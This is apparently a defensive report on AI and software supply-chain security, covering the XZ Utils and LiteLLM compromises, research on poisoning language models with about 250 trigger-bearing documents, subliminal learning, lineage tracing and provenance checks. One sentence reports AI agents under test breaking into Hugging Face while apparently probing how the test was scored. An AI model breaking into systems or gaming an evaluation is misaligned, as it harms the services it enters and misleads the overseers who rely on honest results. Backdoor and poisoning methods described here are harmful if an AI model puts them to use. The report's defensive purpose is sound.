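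The attestation for that version is still in Sigstore's public log and lists the attacker's commit as the source. Anyone who opened the commit could have seen the change. But npm accepted whatever the repository's build platform sent, so anyone who could change the code could also publish the package, and it would have passed npm's signature check.

An attacker can sometimes persuade a maintainer to grant access instead of stealing an account. XZ Utils is a compression library found on most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful fixes. In 2022 several other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. He did, and Jia Tan gained the right to publish releases. Two versions from February and March 2024 contained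 a backdoor that could let the holder of a particular key run commands on affected servers.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor because remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He announced it on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024, before the versions had reached most stable Linux systems. One script that activated the backdoor was in the release archives but not in the public repository, so comparing the two would have revealed a difference. But Jia Tan could also commit to the repository, so the attacker could have put the script there too. Jia Tan's signatures were those of a legitimate maintainer, and no password had been stolen, so Collin could not have solved the problem by changing one.

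### LiteLLM in March and October

LiteLLM sits between a company's applications and the AI models they use, so it often holds the keys to several model providers. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026, and the two attacks left different records.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that on 24 March the attacker bypassed the project's official pipeline and uploaded two versions straight to PyPI, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* reports that neither version had a matching release in the official repository. A provenance check could have caught this attack, because a customer who looked for the matching release would have found none. LiteLLM also reported that users of its official container image were safe, because the image specified exact versions of its components and didn't fetch the two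 new LiteLLM versions.

LiteLLM believes that the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that it ran in its build process and that attackers had compromised five days earlier. On 31 March, TechCrunch reported that Mercor, which recruits specialists to produce training material for AI developers, said it had suffered a cyberattack tied to the LiteLLM compromise. CurrentStack's *When the LLM Gateway Is Compromised* (2026) uses this report as its example of why companies need a plan for such attacks. Mercor's statement isn't evidence that anyone altered its training material. But Mercor is in the same business as the contractor who sold the dialogues, and it was two steps down the supply chain from a compromised security tool that it may never have used.

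In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of material stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. A domain's presence in the archive suggests that someone took data connected with that company, but it doesn't prove that the company itself was broken into.

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes, including signed images, releases from a private repository, and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. On 21 October an attacker got past these controls. LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0 with malware inside.

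*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that somebody at the company had committed to a public repository in May. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, the team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation but never cancelled this one. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter an internal system and copy a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. That token gave access to every repository, and through them the attacker obtained two engineers' tokens.

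Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its one-laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to send customers daily fixes. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the attacker used a third account to delete the workflow's records. The article also gives LiteLLM's first theory of the cause, a recently patched vulnerability, but the company withdrew that theory the next day. Early accounts of an attack are often wrong about the cause, so a buyer should wait for a later one before judging a supplier's conduct.

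The build record for the container image listed its source as a repository under the name Berri-AI, while the real project is under BerriAI, without the hyphen. A person skimming the record would probably miss the difference, but a tool that required the exact name would have rejected the image despite its valid signature.

Checking that a repository's name matches exactly can still be a weak test. Bloom Security, a vendor, found that npm identified trusted repositories by name instead of by their permanent identifiers (Adebayo, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*). GitHub fixed this on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

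The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for less than two hours. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the cloud security firm Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads and saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the upload. There were probably fewer victims than downloads, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's short-lived keys, but this would not have stopped the October attacker, who could get signatures from the pipeline without copying a key.

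### Poisoned data and training machines

Most of the stolen-account attacks above were discovered within hours because the malware did something a computer or an engineer could detect. An attacker who alters a model's training data leaves much less evidence.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) measured how much data such an attacker would have to alter. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each on an amount of text proportional to its size. They mixed in documents that began as normal text, continued with a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and ended in random words. A model that had learned the backdoor would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared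 and behave normally otherwise.

The backdoor worked reliably at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only about 0.00016 per cent of its training text. In this experiment, success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the data. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker must control a certain share, which would make large models harder to poison. The paper reports a similar pattern when the data for fine-tuning was poisoned, and fine-tuning is the kind of training the firm's supplier did.

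The study doesn't establish that 250 documents would teach a model to insert faults in code or recommend paying a false invoice. It tested whether a model would produce gibberish, a simple behaviour chosen because it is harmless and easy to measure. The largest model tested was small by the standards of leading laboratories. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and the backdoor would have to survive any later training. The firm can't use 250 as a safety threshold for its own dialogues, because the figure comes from one attack on models of certain sizes.

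Spot checks are unlikely to catch a small number of poisoned documents. If the web-text dataset holds 100 million documents and 250 are poisoned, a random sample of 59 has about a 0.015 per cent chance of including one. The firm would need to check about 1.2 million documents for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

A provenance record can be accurate even when the data it describes is poisoned. If an attacker edits a web page the day before it is collected, a dataset card that lists the page and collection date as a document's source will still be correct. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) shows that datasets made of links are open to a cheaper version of this attack. Some of the web domains in such a list have expired, and anyone can buy them and put new images at the old addresses. The researchers calculated that $60 would have been enough to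 control 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, without changing the published list of links.

An intruder on the machines that train the model has more choices.

| What the attacker changes | What the supplier's honest record contains | Why a check of the record finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogues, before anyone computes a digest | The digest of the altered dialogues | The file and the digest match |
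| The dialogues, as the training program reads them into memory | The digest of the clean dialogues | The file on disk is still clean |
| The training program's settings, for part of one night | The settings that the engineers chose | The engineers never saw the change |
| The finished weights, before signing | The right data and settings, and the digest of the altered weights | The signature covers the altered weights |

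Every entry in the first row is true. In the other rows, the supplier has recorded its own steps correctly but left out a step it didn't know about. Repeating the training wouldn't expose the intruder, because two runs never match exactly even without tampering. The supplier can make the attack harder by computing digests of the data as the training program loads it and sending its logs to a separate machine that the training staff can't alter. These measures help only if the attacker hasn't also reached that machine.

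An attacker could also replace files on a model hub. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. This gives no particular reason to suspect that they altered hosted models, but it doesn't establish that every file is intact, so a firm that recorded a model's digest before July should compare it with that of the current file.

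### Code review and alerts

SLSA's Source Track could help against attackers who can change the code. The system that hosts the source signs a record of each change, including who made it, whether the branch was protected against direct changes, and whether the project's review rules were met. A buyer can refuse any package whose source lacks such a record, even if its build record is perfect. Only the highest of the track's four levels requires a second trusted person to approve every change.

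Reviewed source and alerts on the release process would have had uneven success against these attacks.

| Attack | A rule that requires reviewed source | An alert on the release process |
|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Unreliable, because the attacker was a maintainer | Little use, because the attacker had the right to release |
| LiteLLM, March | Effective if the buyer refuses packages with no record at all | No use, because the attacker bypassed the process |
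| TanStack, May | No use, because nobody merged the malicious code | Effective if it covers packages from failed runs |
| keyv, August | Probably effective, because the attacker pushed straight to the main branch | Little use if it reaches only the hijacked account |
| dforge-mcp, September | Probably effective, for the same reason | Effective, with 14 minutes to react |
| LiteLLM, October | Unreliable, because the attacker had three staff members' tokens | Effective if someone sees it in time, because the attacker changed the workflow |

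Review is "probably effective" only if the project has someone to do it. A library maintained by one volunteer can't meet a two-person rule, so a buyer who insisted on the rule would have to give up the library. Many packages that large companies depend on have only one volunteer maintainer.

A second approval also protects less than it seems to if one theft can yield both accounts. Suppose each of two engineers has a 2 per cent chance of losing control of an account in a given year. If the two losses are independent, an attacker has a 0.04 per cent chance of getting both. At LiteLLM in October they were not independent, because the owner's token led to the other two, and the owner could also switch off the branch protection, so the second approval added almost no protection. It would have added more if the approver had needed a physical device, as LiteLLM had required until that week.

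CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever somebody changes the conditions that start a release workflow. Projects rarely change these conditions, so false alarms should be few. The alert has to go to someone who is awake and isn't the user whose account made the change. The keyv attack began on a weekday morning, but the October attack on LiteLLM began at about four in the morning in California.

### Replacing stolen credentials

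Changing passwords, keys and tokens would have prevented the October attack on LiteLLM. The exposed master key remained valid for 136 days before the attacker used it. If the company had replaced it at any time in that period, the attacker would have needed another way in. A narrower token would also have helped. The internal system only needed permission to propose code changes, but somebody had given it the owner's token, which allowed any action.

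Replacing a compromised supplier's credentials may not shut out an attacker if some of the old ones still work. Aqua, the company behind Trivy, disclosed an earlier incident on 1 March 2026 and replaced its credentials over the next few days, but it didn't cancel all the old ones at the same time. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), Aqua thinks the attacker could have used a token that still worked to copy the new credentials as the company issued them. That may be how the attacker kept the access used on 19 March, and so how the compromise reached LiteLLM and then Mercor.

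Some recent malware can do more damage if the victim cancels a stolen token immediately. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) warns that in the keyv attack, cancelling the token armed the malicious code. Wiz found a similar mechanism in the TanStack campaign, where a program checked GitHub every minute and could try to wipe the user's files once the token stopped working. The victim therefore has to stop the malware on the infected machine before cancelling the token, and the thief can still use the token in the meantime.

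Customers also have credentials to replace. CloudSEK points out, in a report quoted by Business Standard, that a registry can remove a package in minutes while the copied credentials keep working for weeks or months. If the firm had installed the October version of LiteLLM, it would have had to treat every key on that machine as stolen, even after moving to a clean version.

TanStack is the exception because it had no stored publishing token to steal. The build platform issued a new token for each release, and the attacker took it during the few minutes it was valid. Short-lived tokens removed the risk of a forgotten key, but they didn't protect against hostile code inside the build job.

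The firm can't make these changes for its supplier, but it can ask how many people can publish a new adapter alone, and who would hear about it if one of them did so outside working hours. A supplier with three engineers may well answer that any of them could publish one and nobody else would hear about it. The firm would then know that an attacker who compromised any one of the three engineers' laptops could publish a malicious adapter with a valid signature.

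## Tracing a chain that runs through several organisations

The supplier can at least answer for its own engineers. The base model under the adapter depends on a web crawler, a data vendor and a laboratory, and the supplier has no contract with any of them. If someone finds a fault at the far end of that chain, a warning has to pass through all of these organisations before it reaches the firm.

### A recall through five parties

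Suppose that in March a stranger posted 400 pages on a small-business forum, each advising readers to pay any invoice that contained a certain phrase. In April, a non-profit that crawls the web collected the pages along with billions of others and published the collection for anyone to download. A data-filtering vendor downloaded it, kept the pages that its software rated as useful, and sold the cleaned text to the laboratory. The software was trained on ratings by annotators whom the vendor hired through an agency. The laboratory trained the base model on the text and released the weights, the supplier trained its adapter on top of that model, and the firm deployed both. In November the forum's owner discovers the pages and tells the non-profit.

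| Party | What it can establish | Whom it can ask or warn | Where its trace stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawler | Which of the 400 pages it collected, and when | The forum's owner, and anyone who reads its public notice | It has no list of who downloaded the collection |
| Filtering vendor | Which pages passed the filter, if it kept that version of the filter | Its customers and the annotators' agency | The agency may not know who rated which page |
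| Base-model laboratory | Which training run used the vendor's text | The vendor, and anyone who reads the model's page | It has no list of who built on the weights |
| Fine-tuning supplier | Which version of the base model each adapter needs | Its customers, and the laboratory through a public address | The laboratory owes it no answer |
| Deploying firm | Where it runs the adapter, and since when | The supplier | It knows nothing about the chain above the base model |

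The vendor can easily pass the warning to the laboratory, and the supplier to the firm, because each seller knows its customer. The crawler and the laboratory gave their work away, so they must rely on public notices, as LAION did when it withdrew LAION-5B. If each notice has an even chance of reaching the next party, the firm has a one in four chance of hearing about the forum.

Even a vendor that reads the crawler's notice may fail to find the pages. Cleaning changes the text, so the digests in the crawler's records no longer match anything in the vendor's files. If the forum's pages also appeared on another site, the vendor may have removed the forum's copy as a duplicate, and a search for the forum's address would miss the copy it kept. If the vendor still had its old filter and the April collection, it could run the filter on the collection again. If most of the 400 pages passed, the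 vendor would want to know whether the annotators had made an honest mistake or had been paid to rate such pages highly, and only the agency could help it find out.

The firm might instead read about the forum in the news and trace backwards. It asks the supplier, whose web-text dataset came from the same crawler. The supplier checks the date, finds that the dataset is two years old, and truthfully reports that its data is clean. An engineer at the firm could easily close the case then, even though the pages may have arrived through the base model.

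### Several parents, and copies under one name

The base model in this example has one line of descent, but many models have several. A developer can merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights, and the merged model inherits from both. A distilled model inherits from the larger model it imitates and from the data used to imitate it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that anyone tracing a fault then has to follow every parent's history.

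Gaps in the records make a complete trace much less likely when models have several parents. Suppose each entry naming a parent has a 90 per cent chance of being present and correct. With one parent per generation, a trace through five generations needs five good entries and succeeds 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). With two parents per generation, it needs 62 good entries and succeeds about 0.15 per cent of the time. Real model lineages share ancestors, which reduces the number of entries, but a complete trace still becomes unlikely after a few merges.

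Tracing a model forwards is difficult because it can have so many descendants. Laufer and colleagues found 146 documented descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 on Hugging Face, over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and thirteen of those were quantized copies. IBM could in principle write to the publishers of all 146, but not to anyone who had built on the model without declaring it.

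Cesarano and Monperrus note that users often call a converted copy by the original's name. This can cause a recall that uses digests to miss the copy. If the laboratory publishes the digest of the faulty base model, a company running a quantized copy will compare digests, find no match and conclude that its copy is safe.

The fault is hard to repair even after it has been found. The laboratory could delete the 400 pages and train again, but training is not repeatable, so comparing the new weights with the old ones would not isolate the effect of the pages. The supplier's adapter would not fit the new base model, so the supplier would have to train and test another one, as would everyone else who had built on the old weights.

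A full lineage would also include decisions. A laboratory usually saves many versions of a model during training and releases one that passes its tests. Cesarano and Monperrus observe that changing a test's pass mark can alter which version reaches customers, even when the data and training settings stay the same.

### What the existing formats can record

Cesarano and Monperrus claim that in-toto and SLSA can't represent this kind of history because both frameworks model steps with a single parent and a repeatable result, but the specifications allow more than that.

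A SLSA build record lists the artifacts that went into a build, with a digest for each. If the supplier merged two models, the record could list both and the proportions used. SLSA describes linked attestations as a hypergraph, a graph in which one connection can join any number of artifacts. In in-toto, each participant records the digests of all the files it used and produced, according to DevGuard's *The In-Toto Framework*. The SLSA format does not require a repeatable process. It gives outsiders enough information to rebuild an artifact "if desired", but a record of a training run can be accurate even if nobody can repeat the run.

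Neither in-toto nor SLSA limits what a predicate can describe. The in-toto project maintains a set of vetted predicates for common purposes, and SLSA's guidance is to "invent a new one" if none is suitable. A laboratory could therefore write a predicate for its release decision that lists the tests and pass marks.

So the claim is too strong if it is about what the formats can express. Cesarano and Monperrus have a stronger case in their second complaint, that no convention exists for what each organisation in a chain should attest, in how much detail, and to whom. If the vendor invents one predicate for filtering and the laboratory another for training, the firm's software won't be able to interpret either. The vendor and the laboratory would also have to agree on what counts as an input. An attestation could accurately list either "the April crawl" or "these 2 billion pages from the April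 crawl", but only the second would help someone looking for the forum.

The list of inputs may also be incomplete, because SLSA requires only "best effort" for it, even at Build Level 3. A model may therefore have a second parent that the list omits.

In-toto can check that the files used in one step match those produced by an earlier one, but only if somebody has specified in advance which steps should happen and whose keys should sign them. A laboratory can do this for its own pipeline, but nobody could have done it for the five-party chain, because the crawl operator didn't know that the vendor existed and the laboratory didn't know about the supplier.

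SLSA's draft *dependency provenance* format suits such a chain better. Each organisation records the outside components it takes in. The format was designed for software packages, but the supplier could use the same approach to record the base model's name, version and digest, whether it had verified the laboratory's signature, and where to find the laboratory's provenance. The supplier needs to know only its immediate source, and a later investigator can follow the references from one organisation to the next.

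The references may soon run out. Even at the draft's highest level, an organisation may mark the upstream provenance as unavailable, or state that it did not try to verify it. Either entry is better than a blank field, because it shows whether the laboratory published nothing or the supplier didn't look. But the firm could receive a top-level record for a base model even if nobody had disclosed anything about the model's training.

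### Subliminal learning

When one model generates training data for another, inspecting that data can't always make up for missing lineage information. Cloud and colleagues showed why in experiments published in 2025.

Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats, and then asked it to continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. The output did not mention cats. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these numbers alone. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student sometimes inherited the teacher's trait, and when asked about its favourite animal might answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" They called this subliminal learning. They also reported that a teacher trained to behave harmfully could pass on that tendency through filtered data. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, and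 they did not observe it when their base models differed.

They gave a mathematical reason for this. If teacher and student start from the same weights and training moves the teacher's by a small amount Δ, the teacher's output for any input differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects the output. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step and Δ, which would be negative if the step moved away from the teacher's change, is proportional to ΔᵀJᵀJΔ. This is the squared length of JΔ, so it can't be negative. The student therefore never steps away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the student had started from different weights, its J would be different, and the dot product could be negative.

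The proof covers one small step and a teacher altered by training, so it does not strictly explain the cat experiment, in which an instruction altered the teacher's behaviour. In experiments, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

The 2026 paper proposes a limit on the effect, which it attributes to LoRA, the usual method for training adapters. It concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the OpenAI results also depended on LoRA. If the paper is right, a developer who updates all of a model's weights has less to worry about, but this would do little to reassure the firm, because its supplier trained an adapter.

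Suppose a language model wrote half of the supplier's 20,000 dialogues. A reviewer could read every one and find only polite, accurate answers to customers. If the model that wrote them had the same base as the supplier's model, the adapter could still have picked up some of the writing model's other tendencies. Filtering for bad content would not help, because the dialogues contain none. The firm would have to know which model wrote them, which base it came from, and what instructions and earlier training it had received. "Generated with a Llama model" would not be enough, since the tendency could come from someone's fine-tuning of Llama or from a prompt.

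Nobody has shown that a tendency to approve fraudulent invoices would pass through customer-service dialogues in this way. The firm has reason to ask which model wrote the dialogues, but not to assume that its own model picked up the tendency just because the two belong to the same family.

### Why parties withhold records

The laboratory may know exactly which pages it used and still refuse to say. Cesarano and Monperrus give several reasons why a developer might keep its lineage private, including that its training procedure may be a trade secret. The filtering vendor has a similar interest, because a rival that saw which pages passed and failed could train a filter to imitate the vendor's. A publisher that licensed its archive to the laboratory may have forbidden the laboratory to disclose its contents.

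Disclosure can also increase a developer's legal exposure. Copyright owners can tell from a list of sources whether they have a case. A laboratory that searches for the 400 pages and finds them creates evidence that a customer could later use against it, so its lawyers may prefer that nobody searches, even if its engineers want to know whether the pages are there.

Other parties stay silent because they don't know the answer. The supplier did not know how its contractor's dialogues were written, and the vendor may never have asked the agency who its annotators were.

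The firm should try to find out which reason applies. If the vendor is afraid of competitors, it may show its records to the firm's auditor under a confidentiality agreement. If a licence forbids disclosure, the laboratory can ask the publisher for permission. Neither approach works if the vendor never kept the records, and the firm may discover this only after months of negotiating over confidentiality.

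### What large developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models. The average was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

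The fall in the average score overstates how much less companies disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators more demanding and scored four companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, for the first time. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the three highest scorers, published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

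A developer can release a model's weights without releasing records of its data. Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs had an average score of 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models many more people build on, averaged 30. A supplier is therefore quite likely to have started from a model whose developer discloses little about its data.

Even a high score might not help in a recall. Under one indicator, a laboratory discloses its five largest sources for each way of acquiring data, such as crawling or licensing. It could do this in full without mentioning a small-business forum. A high score also does not show that the disclosures are true.

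Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. There are exceptions outside that group, such as K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters that a university institute in Abu Dhabi launched in September 2026. WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026) reports that the institute was releasing the training data and methodology as well as the weights and code. If the supplier had built on one of these models, the firm could search the data for the forum without waiting for anyone's reply, but it would still have to trust that the institute had published all the data it used.

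### Contracts that reach past the supplier

A buyer with some bargaining power can ask for records in the contract. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a guide for manufacturers from the law firm Foley, recommends requiring a bill of materials and a history of the model, with a promise that both are materially accurate and complete. It also advises requiring the vendor to update them whenever it retrains the model or changes an important dataset, and to warn the customer before a change reaches production. If the vendor won't reveal some details, the guide suggests placing them in escrow or letting an outside reviewer see them.

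In a long chain, the most important clause is the flow-down, which obliges a vendor to impose the same duties on its own subcontractors. With such a clause, the supplier would have had to get writing records from its dialogue contractor, and the filtering vendor, if the laboratory had insisted, would have had to get rating records from the agency.

A flow-down works only where each party has a contract with the next. The supplier downloaded the base model under a public licence, which usually disclaims all warranties, and the vendor took its pages from a free public collection. The recall depended on public notices at these same two points, and the firm's contract cannot oblige the laboratory or the crawler to do anything. At most, the firm can require the supplier to watch for their announcements and accept the cost if it misses one.

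Contracts can also allow long delays. If every party in the chain had a contract that gave it 72 hours to pass on a warning, a warning from the crawler could take 12 days to reach the firm. An honest supplier would find it easy to accept a clause requiring each party to forward warnings the same day.

Foley warns that a vendor's self-attestation alone may not be strong enough evidence for major litigation or a forensic investigation. The firm still has to trust that the subcontractors' records are true, or pay someone to examine them.

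### Disclosure duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires laboratories to disclose information about their models whether or not they have a contract with the people who use them. The provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content used to train it. It must also give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems. This documentation must include the type and origin of the training data and how the provider selected it. Both duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

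The public summary is broad. Under the European Commission's template, a large provider that scraped the web lists the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content it took from them, and the forum would probably not be among them. The template is more useful for the dialogue problem, because providers are asked to name any models on the market that generated synthetic training data for them.

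The documentation for downstream companies could be more detailed, but an open-weight laboratory may not have to produce it. The Act exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from this duty, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. The supplier probably has no duty as a model provider either. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and training an adapter takes a tiny fraction of that.

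The Commission could not fine providers for breaching these duties until August 2026, so there is very little enforcement to judge them by. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early evidence on voluntary compliance, Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. A buyer reading a summary must still trust that the provider categorised its data honestly.

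### Disclosing one fact from a private list

The forum's victims need to know only whether 400 particular pages are on the laboratory's list of sources. Cesarano and Monperrus propose signed claims that would disclose selected facts about an artifact's lineage and keep the rest private. SLSA already recommends its summary attestations to makers of closed-source software for this purpose, but anyone relying on these attestations has to trust the verifier.

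Cryptography can reduce the need for that trust. The laboratory could compute a digest for every page in its training text and sort the digests. It would then compute a new digest from each neighbouring pair, and repeat this until only one remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The laboratory would publish the final digest when it released the model, and couldn't change the list of digests afterwards without changing the final one.

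When the crawler announces the tainted pages, the laboratory can prove that a page is on the list by revealing its digest and the digests needed to recompute the final one. For a list of a billion pages, that takes about 30 digests. To prove that a page is absent, the laboratory reveals the two neighbouring entries that the page's digest would have fallen between. Outsiders learn almost nothing else about the list.

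The crawler and the laboratory would need to agree on how to clean a page before computing its digest, and a slightly altered copy of a tainted page would still go undetected. A more serious weakness is that the tree proves what is on the laboratory's list, but nothing connects the list to the weights. A laboratory that trained on other pages and left them off the list could still give a valid proof that they are not on it.

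Such a scheme would also need laboratories to take part. Cesarano and Monperrus expect that contracts or regulation will ultimately have to require some disclosures, since the reasons for secrecy remain even when disclosure takes little technical effort.

### Receipts from intermediaries

Suppose the contractor admits that it generated half of the dialogues with a commercial model accessed through a reseller's API. The contractor may still not know which model produced them. Audits have found resellers whose services failed checks of the model's identity.

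Guan (2026) proposes signed receipts for such requests in *AEX*. The contractor's program would add a field to its request asking for an attestation. The issuer, typically the model's provider, would compute one digest from the request and another from the answer, and sign the two together. If the reseller had secretly rewritten the request, the request digest would not match what the contractor sent. A reseller that changes something for a legitimate reason, such as to remove personal details, can sign its own receipt for the change, and the contractor can decide whether to accept it.

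Many services send an answer in pieces as the model writes it. AEX computes a digest for each piece and combines it with a running digest of everything before it, so a missing, added or reordered piece changes the final digest. The contractor can also mark the attestation as required. A service that can't provide one should then return an error, so that nobody mistakes an unsigned answer for a signed one.

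A receipt is only as reliable as its issuer. If the reseller signs in its own name and the contractor accepts that, the receipt shows what the reseller claims to have received and returned. Guan also states that AEX does not prove which weights produced an answer or that no hidden prompt influenced it. Those are the facts that matter for subliminal learning, so a provider could have issued a genuine receipt for every number sequence in the cat experiment.

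AEX is still a proposal with a prototype, which Guan tested on a local simulation of a provider and its intermediaries. Even if providers adopted it now, it would not help with the existing dialogues, because the contractor would have had to request receipts when generating those dialogues.

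## Testing a claim without relying on the supplier

The firm can test some claims itself or pay someone unconnected with the supplier to test them. How much it can test depends on what it can obtain.

| What the tester needs | What the test can establish | What the tester still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether a package came from that code | The authors of the code, and the compiler |
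| Training records and data | Whether the recorded steps lead to the delivered weights | Whoever produced the data |
| A processor that signs what it runs | Which program trained the model, and on which files | The chip maker, and anyone who could open the machine |
| Model weights | Whether one model descends from another | The origin of the model used for comparison |
| Only a model's answers | Whether the model resembles a known one more than unrelated models do | That nobody disguised the answers |

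### Rebuilding a package from source

An outside engineer can recompile the inference library and compare digests if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source and environment always produce the same bytes. If the digests match, an attacker who altered the package must also have altered the second build. The altered TanStack packages would have failed this comparison.

Two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them, unless somebody has worked to prevent it. Packaging tools may record the time of the build, the name of the engineer's folder, or a list of files in whatever order the disk returned them. Developers working on Debian, a version of Linux, began removing such differences systematically in 2013, for example by making tools read a fixed date from a shared setting instead of the clock. The great majority of Debian's packages now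 rebuild exactly in the project's tests. If nobody has prepared a package in this way, a mismatch is much more likely to come from a harmless difference, such as a timestamp, than from an attack.

Few buyers will do this work themselves, but they can use an independent rebuilder, an organisation that compiles other people's packages and publishes the results. Google launched one, OSS Rebuild, in July 2025. It works out how to build popular packages from npm, PyPI and the Rust registry, compiles them on its own machines, and compares the results with the published packages, ignoring harmless differences such as compression settings. If they match, it signs a build record. The package's maintainers don't have to do anything.

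The buyer then has to trust Google or require several rebuilders to agree. Suppose each of three rebuilders has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. If the compromises are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is one in a million. If all three download the same compiler, an attacker who alters it can compromise them all, so the risk is much closer to that of a single rebuilder.

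A rebuild can't show that the source is safe. An honest rebuilder would have reproduced the keyv malware from the official repository and reported a match.

### Why retrained weights differ

The same comparison normally fails for the adapter, because parallel processors can add the same numbers in different orders, and the order affects rounding. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, so their rounding differences are smaller, but they still occur.

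A digest mismatch after retraining does not make tampering any more or less likely. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that signed build records still require the buyer to trust whoever signed them.

Cesarano and Monperrus go too far in calling training inherently non-reproducible. Results can differ between runs because software adds numbers in a varying order for speed, but developers can choose otherwise. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a setting that selects repeatable operations where they exist and stops with an error where they don't. Its documentation doesn't guarantee identical results across versions or types of hardware. Still, a supplier that trained an adapter on a single processor with this setting, and recorded its software exactly, could probably produce the same file again, though a customer who wants this has to ask before training starts.

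### Rechecking the steps around training

Much of the work done on a model before and after training is already repeatable. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the whole process into steps, repeating the ones that always give the same result, and reserving special measures for training itself. They call this compositional verification.

For the letter-sorting model, an auditor with the supplier's files could filter the web text and split it into tokens again, comparing digests after each step. The auditor could also repeat the conversion of the trained weights to another file format. If a digest doesn't match, the auditor knows which step to investigate.

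This could also help with quantized models, whose signatures don't connect them to the original. If the person who made the smaller file states which tool, version and settings they used, the firm can run the same conversion on the signed original and compare the two files. Some quantization methods adjust the weights using sample text, so the firm would also need that text, and the calculations would have to give exactly the same results each time.

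The remaining step to check is training. Cesarano and Monperrus mention one proposal, which is to run it several times, measure how much honest results vary, and check whether the supplier's model falls within that range. This could expose a supplier that used a completely different dataset. It would probably be much less useful for detecting the 20 planted dialogues imagined earlier, because their effect on the weights could easily be smaller than the normal variation between runs. An auditor could compare the models' behaviour instead, but would have to know which phrase to try.

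### Rerunning part of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposed a way to check training without repeating all of it. The trainer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, along with the settings and a list of the examples used in each interval. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the resulting weights W′ with the recorded weights W. The verifier accepts the interval if the distance ‖W − W′‖ is less than a tolerance δ. The tolerance has to be large enough to allow for rounding but much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models.

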